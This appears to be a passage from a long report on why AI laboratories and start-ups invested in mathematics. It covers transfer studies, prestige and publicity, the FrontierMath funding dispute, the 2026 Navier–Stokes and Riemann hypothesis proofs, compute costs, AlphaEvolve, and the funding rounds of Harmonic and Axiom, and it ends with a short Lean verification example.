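Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, give the most direct comparison between subjects. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one subject each and then tested every copy on all four subjects. The table shows the gain in percentage points:

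| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on mathematics improved science scores the least of the four subjects. Even the 9-point gain is questionable, because it took the model from about 11% to 20% on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. Presumably many answers still weren't in a readable form.

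The order of training mattered too. A model that learned science and then mathematics lost 12.9 points of its science score, while one that learned mathematics first scored 2.5 points higher in science than a model trained on science alone. A laboratory could avoid some of the damage by choosing the right order or by mixing the subjects.

Cheng and colleagues found losses in areas that matter to a company selling a chatbot. After training on mathematics, their Qwen model's score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. It also did worse on a test of refusing harmful requests. Huan and colleagues had found that instruction-following improved slightly with the same base model and nearly the same problems, so small changes in either direction probably depend on details of the training and testing.

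To explain why some skills improve while others decline, Cheng and colleagues looked at how the model solved 240 questions, 16 times each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it. In their mathematical account, reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most and drops the others. On a new task, the model's chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes:

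**chance after training = probability of strategies both kept and suitable / probability of all strategies kept**

The probabilities on the right are those before training. Suppose a model handles a scheduling request by calculating 50% of the time, searching through cases 30% of the time, and asking the user for missing information 20% of the time. Training on mathematics keeps only the first two strategies. The chance of a suitable strategy then rises from 50% to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, if the request calls for calculation, but falls from 20% to zero if it calls for asking the user.

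Real training doesn't fit this account exactly. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. At least one gain is also hard to attribute to presentation. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen model almost never solved at first, its success rate per attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

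### Would another subject have done as well?

If training on mathematics improves general reasoning only as much as training on any other subject would, this benefit is a reason to train on reasoning problems in general, but not to choose mathematics over other subjects.

Yin and colleagues trained one copy of their model on mathematics with automatic checking and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. For the chat requests, the reward came from a second model that had learned human preferences and never saw a correct answer. The results were surprisingly close:

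| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500-problem sample) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (average of 2024 to 2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics had a clear advantage over training on chat only on the AIME. The two copies were about equally good at programming, and the one trained on chat was better at conversation. Yin and colleagues checked the errors on the MATH sample and found that most of the improvement came from fewer mistakes in reasoning rather than better presentation.

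Other studies have found that training on other material can improve a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model got better at hard mathematics after further training on puzzles alone. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models learned from a larger teacher model, and questions about code or science improved their mathematics about as much as mathematical questions did. The choice of teacher affected the results more than the subject of the questions did.

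Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, so training on any reasoning task could bring out what the model had learned. Logic and puzzles were probably rarer in that data, which would explain why the model needed direct training on them. This fits DeepSeek's view that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened what R1's base model could already do.

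The case for mathematics then rests largely on cost. Mathematics problems come with stored answers, while the chat experiment needed a reward model trained on a large collection of human preferences. But a company with a popular chatbot already has good reason to collect those preferences, so the saving might be small.

Commercial demand for programming could explain some of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, because training on code can also raise mathematics scores. In the *Magistral* experiment, training on code alone raised the mathematics score by 17.5 points, compared with about 30 for training on mathematics. So a company that cared only about its programming customers could still have made a good deal of progress on final-answer problems without trying to. This transfer doesn't explain AlphaProof or the graders that laboratories trained for written proofs, because those took deliberate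 work on mathematics.

### What small open models can't settle

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, and many used Qwen models. The leading laboratories train much larger models for much longer, and they don't publish comparisons of the same model trained with and without mathematics. Transfer could be stronger in a larger model, which may better represent what different problems have in common. It could also be weaker, because a model that is already good at programming has less to gain.

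Every base model's pretraining data also included mathematical text, so the experiments measure the effect of additional mathematical training. They can't show how well a model would reason without any. Testing that would require pretraining a new model on text with the mathematics removed.

Most of the tests are also close to mathematics. Graduate physics and chemistry questions often need calculation, programming exercises have definite solutions, and logic puzzles resemble small proofs. Improvement on these tests is weak evidence that a model would write a better contract or plan a better biology experiment.

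Bubeck's argument was about reasoning that stays consistent over hours or days, which none of these experiments tested. Huan and colleagues limited training answers to about 16,000 tokens, and Yin and colleagues to about 3,000. Both studies rewarded correct final answers, so their results can't show whether learning to write Olympiad proofs helps with anything else. Training on proofs might well help more than training on final-answer problems, because a proof grader penalises lucky guesses that would pass a check against a stored answer, but nobody has published a controlled test.

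### Transferring the method instead of the skill

Bubeck's second claim, that the training methods are general, has better support. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the training method carried over to logic puzzles much better than mathematical skill did. Training on mathematics raised their model's score on the puzzles by 9 points, while applying the same procedure directly to the puzzles raised it by 77 points, to almost 98%.

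That procedure, GRPO, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, and DeepSeek later used it more widely in R1. Yang and colleagues note that researchers developed most later improvements to GRPO on mathematics and code, while others applied it to logic and puzzles.

Mathematics is convenient for developing such methods because automatic checking quickly shows developers whether a change to the algorithm helps. In a subject without automatic checking, a disappointing result might be due only to unreliable grading.

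Some of what transfers, such as the habit of using tools, falls between a skill and a method. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained models to use a code interpreter on mathematical problems alone, and the models then used it successfully in other reasoning tasks. The interface and rewards were designed to keep the habit from depending on the subject.

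A training method still needs a reliable way to judge attempts in the new subject. GRPO worked immediately on logic puzzles because a program can check the answers, but this is often not possible in biology. OpenAI's undisclosed method for written proofs might be more useful there, but the company hasn't shown whether it works outside mathematics.

A skill that a model gains from mathematics benefits only the laboratory that trained it, unlike a published method, which every competitor can use. When DeepSeek published GRPO, it became free for Mistral, Alibaba's rivals and university groups to use. The prospect of learning better methods is therefore a stronger commercial reason to work on mathematics for a laboratory that keeps its methods secret, as OpenAI largely has.

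### Is spillover a kind of demand?

Spillover counts as derived demand when a laboratory trains on mathematics only because doing so improves a product that customers already buy, such as a programming assistant.

*Magistral* reports that training on mathematics raised the programming score by 15.6 points, while training on code raised it by 20. These figures suggest that, for someone who cared only about that score, mathematics would be the better choice if it cost less than about 78% as much as code. It might have cost that little, since final answers are easier to check than programs, but Mistral did not publish the cost of either run. A laboratory would probably train on both.

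However, the programming tests are a poor guide to revenue. DeepSeek's R1 improved far less at repairing real software than at mathematics or contest programming. If the training carried over strongly to paid work, R1 should have improved more at software repair.

Bubeck and Ryu also described a more distant goal than a programming assistant, an "automated researcher" that could work on scientific problems alone for long periods. Nobody was buying such a system when OpenAI began its work on mathematics, so any commercial motive for building one depended on expected demand. A researcher who wants to build general intelligence for its own sake may hope for the same spillover without thinking about customers.

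Spillover is therefore a rival to the purely demand-driven explanation, which counts only what customers pay for mathematics itself, but not always to demand in the broader sense. Telling the cases apart would require seeing what a laboratory did after it learned that mathematics had not improved its products. If it cut the mathematical training, the motive was probably derived demand, but if it continued, it must have had another reason.

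## What did laboratories gain in prestige and publicity?

A laboratory may keep training on mathematics, even if its other products don't improve, because the results are good for its reputation. Prestige is its standing among researchers, recruits and rival laboratories, while publicity is the effect of a result on customers, investors and the press. The two usually rise together, but not always. In September 2026, OpenAI's solution to a famous problem made news around the world but lost the company the goodwill of many mathematicians.

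### Why mathematics displays well

A mathematics score is easier to present than a claim that a new model writes better business letters, because customers have no agreed way to check such a claim. Anyone with the answer key can mark a final-answer test, and people already know roughly what a good human result is. Most customers also know what a gold medal means, though few could judge an Olympiad proof.

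Mathematics also always has a harder test. When models get nearly everything right, a laboratory can move on to problems that mathematicians wrote for stronger students. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Noam Brown recalled that even in 2024 laboratories showed GSM8K scores with every new model, then MATH for a short time, then the AIME and then the USAMO. Research problems are harder than contest problems. Alexander Wei estimated that a research problem takes about 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long as an Olympiad problem, while the Millennium Prize Problems have taken people's whole lives. Wei thought those were still very far away, but OpenAI announced a solution to one of them about a year later.

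### Mathematics in model launches

The announcements of new models in 2024 and 2025 followed roughly the order that Brown remembered:

| Date | Model | Main mathematics tests in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | GSM8K, MATH |
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | AIME |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | AIME, FrontierMath |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | AIME |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | USAMO |
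| August 2025 | GPT-5 | AIME, FrontierMath |

These scores are less precise than they look. Developers usually combine the year's two AIME exams, which gives 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. If a model can solve half of all such questions, its score on a random 30 of them has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3, its chart showed the score Grok got by making 64 attempts and choosing the most common answer, but left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini. Grok 3 scored below o3-mini's strongest setting on first attempts alone. OpenAI employees publicly objected that the comparison was unfair, though nobody disputed which answers were correct.

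Laboratories differed in how much weight they gave mathematics. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had optimized somewhat less for competition problems and more for the tasks that businesses use language models for. The demand-driven explanation would predict this choice. But Anthropic still included an AIME score in the announcement, so even a company following its customers saw some value in showing one.

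### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred new, very hard problems whose answers a program could check. The best models then available solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 25%. The score was impressive partly because the problems were not public, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers from the web.

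On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a user of the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was keeping back for independent tests.

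Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

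That test came in April 2025, after OpenAI released o3 to the public, and o3 scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had since changed.

The payment shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for a hard mathematics test in 2024, before anyone knew how well o3 would do. Its researchers would have wanted one even without the publicity, since they couldn't measure progress with tests on which their models already scored near the maximum. The secrecy is harder to explain as a research need. It also reduced the publicity value of the score, because outsiders are impressed by a score only if they trust whoever set the test.

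### Other signs of motive before 2026

Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, recalled on the same podcast that Sam Altman had included Olympiad gold in his slides when he pitched OpenAI to the firm in 2021. She remembered thinking it seemed very far away. Altman evidently thought the goal would impress investors, even before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had few customers of any kind. But Huang was speaking four years later, to the team that had just reached the goal, and we can't tell from a slide whether Altman chose it for its publicity value or because he considered it a good measure of intelligence.

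Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, made the accusation more directly in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). He said the main laboratories were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investment. Harris is a critic of the companies and has no inside knowledge of their decisions, so the slide is better evidence than his opinion.

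The laboratories also quarrelled over who could announce first. OpenAI published its Olympiad result on Saturday 19 July 2025, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google followed on Monday. The blogger xquant writes in *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up* that Olympiad officials had discussed waiting a week so that the students could celebrate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had held back out of respect for the Olympiad board's request. Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken to one organiser, who asked it to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so.

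Neither company was selling anything in this dispute, and OpenAI said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical skill for several months. The companies had no reason to argue publicly over a two-day lead unless they cared about credit.

Laboratories also recruited former Olympiad medallists, both to produce training data and for permanent jobs. The blogger found advertisements, possibly all from xAI, that offered medallists up to $65 an hour to write proofs for training or to grade a model's proofs. Because this work was a purchase of training data, it is little evidence of prestige. Permanent jobs are better evidence. In the blogger's count of where Olympiad gold medallists had gone, OpenAI was already among the top four employers before its 2025 result, and was by far the newest company of the four.

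Good results in mathematics may have helped to attract these people, but so would high pay and interesting work. Levent Alpöge, a prizewinning number theorist, left academia after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He called the model "instantly the most interesting thing humanity had ever created" and joined Anthropic in 2024. GPT-4 was poor at competition mathematics, so mathematical prestige can't have drawn him.

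### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

On 31 August 2026 Alpöge posted "Augustus Mirabilis" on X. People at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The next day OpenAI began running an unreleased model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other major questions.

The rumour was wrong. Alpöge had been working in a personal capacity with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Their result does not solve a Millennium problem. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof.

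The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, which tends to smooth the flow. The prize question was whether the flow can still develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI answered that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's system found the proof. OpenAI ran the model as many agents, which could run code, read stored web pages and message others in their group. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, the Euler equations with no outside force, in about 50 hours.

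This made Navier–Stokes look like the best target, so OpenAI moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the effort. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

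The reasons OpenAI gave for its work did not involve customers. It said it started because of the rumour and the sudden improvement in its model, and published the result to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. It also said it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Altman's explanation: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

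An argument over credit began the same day. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for most of a year, partly with OpenAI's tools, and Buckmaster asked whether their private drafts had helped OpenAI's model. OpenAI denied that it had seen their work or looked up their data. It said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times.

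If the allegation about authorship is true, rivalry between the companies affected even whose names appeared on a paper. The case for a prestige motive holds without the allegation, because OpenAI itself says that a rumour about other people's success led it to start.

### What the proof cost

OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion output tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. At a public price of $50 per million tokens, that comes to:

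**130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million**

The price is the one implied by Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, who worked out that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's rates. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, gave $22.5 million for the same number of tokens, which implies a price of $75 per million. The two prices give these totals:

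| | At $50 per million | At $75 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes only (130 billion tokens) | $6.5 million | $9.75 million |
| All problems attempted (300 billion tokens) | $15 million | $22.5 million |

Either way, this is only an estimate. OpenAI used a more capable model than Astra, and nobody outside the company knows what that model costs to run. Public prices also include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own cost per token could be lower. But the calculation leaves out the text that the agents read, the computers that ran their code, the staff, and the training of the model. OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", which fits the estimate but doesn't narrow it much.

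The prize money can't have been the reason for the work, since it would have covered less than a sixth of the estimated cost even if success had been certain. The reason could have been publicity. The proof cost about as much as a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, for which advertisers paid up to $8 million. A laboratory can also keep a failed attempt to itself, so if the agents had found nothing, OpenAI would have lost the computing time but probably very little of its reputation.

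### The Riemann hypothesis and the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history, according to Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The next day Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code on his website. He said he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers.

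He had finished late on 15 November, four days before trading began, and then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce it. In his note he called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it was false. He wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect", but didn't say what it was. US securities law limits what a company may say in public while it is selling shares, so the constraint may have been legal, but this is only a guess.

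The dates give his denial some support. Anyone who wanted to raise the price of the offering would have published the proof before 19 November. The German news site inSüdthüringen, in *Einen Tag nach Börsengang*, took his note to suggest that he had waited to avoid influencing the company's valuation. The way the proof was published also looks unlike a publicity campaign. In August Anthropic had written up a smaller result about the Riemann zeta function on its website, but in November Alpöge posted the proof without announcing it on social media, and the company declined to comment.

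A company can still benefit from good news after its shares start trading. The Caixin opinion column *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* (2026) asked whether the proof's timing was an accident, and called proofs the most cost-effective publicity material for technology giants that want to keep up the story of artificial general intelligence. If the timing was meant to lift the share price, it didn't work. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares fell as low as $76 within days, below the offering price of $83. Investors had other worries, including the cost of data centres, so the fall doesn't show that the proof was worth nothing to Anthropic.

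The proof passed its first checks quickly. On 21 November, both the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The reviewers worked from an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

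International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two other tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. Lean's check doesn't cover that match. The certificate concerns the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge says he has also proved a more general version.

Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof, and by December nobody had published a complete version that people can read. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), and said that the way to a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. According to UA.News'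 *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, people have checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with less confidence than this one.

It is also unclear how much prestige such a proof earns among mathematicians. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the solution but a little disappointed that an AI had found it, according to International Business Times. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement for helicopter makers but have nothing to do with mountaineering. An AI company might be content with that comparison, since it credits the company's product.

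### How much can prestige explain?

The best evidence of a prestige motive comes from 2026, when Anthropic and the owner of xAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and people expected OpenAI to follow. Models could also by then solve problems famous enough to make the news. Neither condition existed in early 2024, when Google DeepMind was preparing AlphaProof. The evidence from the earlier period is the 2021 slide and the payment for FrontierMath, and both could as easily reflect a wish to measure progress as to advertise it.

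A company can also get publicity for work that its researchers began for other reasons. The rumour led OpenAI to spend a week's computing on the Millennium problems, but the company had been training the model that could solve one since 28 August, four days before it acted on the rumour. The model was already doing unusually well on tests that included mathematics.

The 2025 gold medal fits this pattern too. Brown said OpenAI let Wei pursue his technique despite colleagues' doubts because the company gives researchers a lot of freedom. If a company wanted a medal mainly for publicity, its leaders would probably have planned the project themselves and given it a larger team.

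However, the researchers may have wanted prestige for themselves. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, Alpöge told an interviewer that he dreamed of solving the Riemann hypothesis. He had that ambition ten years before he joined Anthropic, whose powerful models and computing budget let him act on it. The company may have gained publicity without seeking it.

Prestige is weakest at explaining why progress was fast. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics for generations, and it gained a $1 million prize in 2000. Many of the best mathematicians alive wanted to solve it and could not. Prestige can make progress easier only indirectly, by attracting people who find better methods. For example, Alpöge's knowledge of number theory helped him steer Claude towards a promising approach, but only because the model was already good enough to follow his guidance.

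### When the publicity turned against the laboratories

A company gets much more publicity for solving a famous problem than for explaining the solution. Wei called the style of OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad proofs "a little atrocious" and said his small team had not worked hard to make them readable. Hard-to-read proofs were harmless in a school contest with known solutions, but they became a serious complaint once AI systems were settling questions that mathematicians had hoped to learn from.

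In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which made recommendations on using AI in their field and had the support of the International Mathematical Union. One participant, Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that companies often keep important details private because of the commercial interest, and gave the long wait for AlphaProof's methods as an example.

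A stronger protest followed the Navier–Stokes announcement. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published a letter saying that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas. They also complained that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work.

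The letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Gowers published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the letter criticizes, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages written over several decades. He expected mathematicians to work through AI proofs together in the same way.

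The protest had some effect on OpenAI. The day before the letter appeared, the company withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after criticism from researchers there. It then helped to set up an independent group of leading mathematicians to advise it. When OpenAI released another 722 papers on 6 October, it said it had followed all but one of the group's guidelines, which had asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that are not public. OpenAI refused, saying it needed such tests to develop tools for science.

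The capability that a mathematical result demonstrates to investors can also frighten the public. Hindustan Times called mathematics an "unusual form of marketing" for OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that it had begun to backfire as Americans became more sceptical of AI. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, a researcher left Anthropic over safety concerns, and within hours fears about AI had overshadowed the proof.

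Anger among mathematicians could change how much a laboratory spends on mathematics. In the simple model of a laboratory's choice, which uses invented figures, the laboratory spent $30 million on mathematics and gained $40 million in benefits, including $10 million from prestige. If anger turned that $10 million gain into a $10 million loss, total benefits would fall to $20 million, less than the laboratory spent, and it would have reason to cut back. OpenAI did not cut back after September, perhaps because it expected the anger to pass or valued the research enough to accept the damage.

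## Who paid for AI mathematics, how much, and for what return?

Large laboratories, investors in start-ups, charitable donors and governments have all put money into AI mathematics. The laboratories probably spent the most, but they publish little about it. Start-ups usually announce how much they raise, so investment in them is easier to examine. The two best known, Harmonic and Axiom, have raised more than half a billion dollars between them without announcing any revenue.

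### Joint costs at the large laboratories

Most of an AI laboratory's spending is what economists call a joint cost. It supports mathematics and other abilities at once, so no calculation can show how much went to mathematics, just as none can show how much of a sheep's feed went into its wool rather than its meat. Pretraining uses text on every subject, the same chips run every kind of training, and a better method of reinforcement learning helps with programming as well as mathematics.

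DeepSeek published enough figures to show how much this matters. It put the computing for DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, compared with $202,000 for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. About a third of the checkable problems in its reinforcement learning data were mathematical. If every problem used the same amount of computing, there are at least three ways to say what the mathematics cost:

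| Way of counting | Calculation | Cost of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost of including mathematics in the reinforcement learning | a third of $202,000 | about $67,000 |
| Proportional share of all the training | a third of $5.8 million | about $1.9 million |
| Cost of building the model for mathematics alone | $5.6 million + $67,000 | about $5.7 million |

The last figure is more than 80 times the first, but both are correct. A laboratory that is training a general model anyway should compare the added cost with the benefits. A company that wants only a mathematics model and has no existing model to build on must pay the full $5.7 million. The proportional share is an accounting convention that doesn't help with either decision.

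The added cost also includes the value of whatever else the laboratory could have done with the same chips and people. Suppose a mathematics run uses chips that would rent for $1 million, but delays a programming product that would have earned $5 million in the meantime. The run has then cost the laboratory $5 million. These trade-offs matter most when chips are scarce, and outsiders can't see them.

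At assumed or public prices, AlphaProof's main computing cost about $8.6 million and the Navier–Stokes proof at least $6.5 million. The core of OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad team was three people. A single ambitious project therefore seems to cost millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. These figures leave out most salaries, failed attempts and the underlying general models, so they don't add up to any laboratory's total spending. They suggest that a laboratory could start such a project without expecting large sales from it.

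### AlphaEvolve and savings inside Google

A laboratory can also benefit from this kind of research without selling it. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. In this system, Gemini models generate changes to a computer program, another program runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs.

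The financial return came from applying AlphaEvolve to Google's own computers. A machine that has run out of memory can't take on more work even if its processors are idle, so it matters which jobs go to which machine. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs, which Google said recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. It also sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

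Google did not give the savings in dollars, but 0.7% of every $10 billion in annual computing costs is $70 million. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $52 billion on capital investments in 2024, mostly servers and data centres, so the scheduling rule could plausibly save a few hundred million dollars a year, many times the cost of AlphaProof's computing.

At most part of this is a return on mathematics. AlphaEvolve did not learn to schedule jobs by studying Olympiad proofs, but it shares a method with the systems that did study them, in which a model makes many attempts and a program scores them. Mathematical problems were a good place to develop that method, and FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had used it on an open question in combinatorics in 2023. But Google's engineers could have developed it on scheduling from the start. The scheduling rule had been running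 for over a year by May 2025, so Google's managers could have known about the savings when they backed that summer's Olympiad attempt, though no public evidence shows that the savings influenced them.

### What investors paid for Harmonic and Axiom

Start-ups have fewer joint costs, because mathematics and its applications are all they work on. Their funding is therefore the clearest price anyone has put on AI mathematics:

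| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Uses or customers named around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Harmonic | $75 million | $325 million | Software engineering, industrial design, medical technology |
| July 2025 | Harmonic | $100 million | nearly $900 million | Blockchain, financial services, aerospace |
| October 2025 | Axiom | $64 million | $300 million | Finance, aircraft and chip design |
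| November 2025 | Harmonic | $120 million | $1.45 billion | Industries where reliability is critical |
| March 2026 | Axiom | $200 million | $1.6 billion | Companies that use AI-written code |

Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the trading app Robinhood, founded Harmonic in 2023. Its system, Aristotle, writes proofs in Lean. When Sequoia led the first large round, Harmonic was reporting a 90% success rate on the miniF2F benchmark, according to the business site Verdict. SVDaily reported that by July 2025 Achim was presenting Aristotle as a way to write verified software and check existing code. Harmonic raised $120 million in its third round (SVDaily, *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C*), which Nvidia joined in January 2026 (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026).

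Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* lists mathematicians and researchers as users of Aristotle but reports no revenue. Anyone can use Aristotle for free within limits. According to its timeline, Harmonic also began sponsoring mathematicians' research in January 2026, so it was paying some of the people most likely to want its product.

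Carina Hong left a doctorate at Stanford to found Axiom in 2025 and began pitching it before she had a product. At that point she planned to sell to hedge funds and quantitative traders, according to The Information. By the time the first round closed, the company aimed to build an "AI mathematician" and apply it later in finance and engineering, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025). Five months later its main market was software, and SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) hardly mentions finance.

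Between those two rounds, Axiom solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam competition, though only eight within the time limit, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reported that Axiom had no revenue in early 2026. Sacra's figures for the round differ from the final ones, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the lead investor's statement that the new money would help "bring initial products to market". Axiom gives mathematicians some of its tools for free, including a set of programs for working with Lean proofs and a tool, described in t3n's *KI als Boost für die Mathematik?* (2026), for finding mathematical patterns.

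Early investors can make a paper gain before a company has any customers. Investors put $75 million into Harmonic in 2024 for about 23% of the company. The next two rounds would have diluted that stake to about 19%, which was worth roughly $270 million at the November 2025 valuation. The gain reflects later investors' expectations. It becomes cash only if somebody buys the shares, which in the long run probably depends on the company's sales to customers.

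Nor does a high valuation mean that investors thought success was likely. If we ignore later dilution and the years of waiting, the chance of success at which an investor breaks even is:

**break-even chance = valuation today / value if the company succeeds**

An 8% chance that Axiom will one day be worth $20 billion would be enough to justify a valuation of $1.6 billion.

### How to prove that a program is correct

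Both companies now plan to sell formal verification, which means proving that software or a chip design does what its specification requires. A Lean file can hold both a program and a proof about it. Here is a tiny program for withdrawing money from a bank account, with a proof that it is correct:

```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  balance - amount

theorem withdraw_correct (balance amount : ℕ)
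    (enough : amount ≤ balance) :
    withdraw balance amount + amount = balance := by
  unfold withdraw
  omega
```

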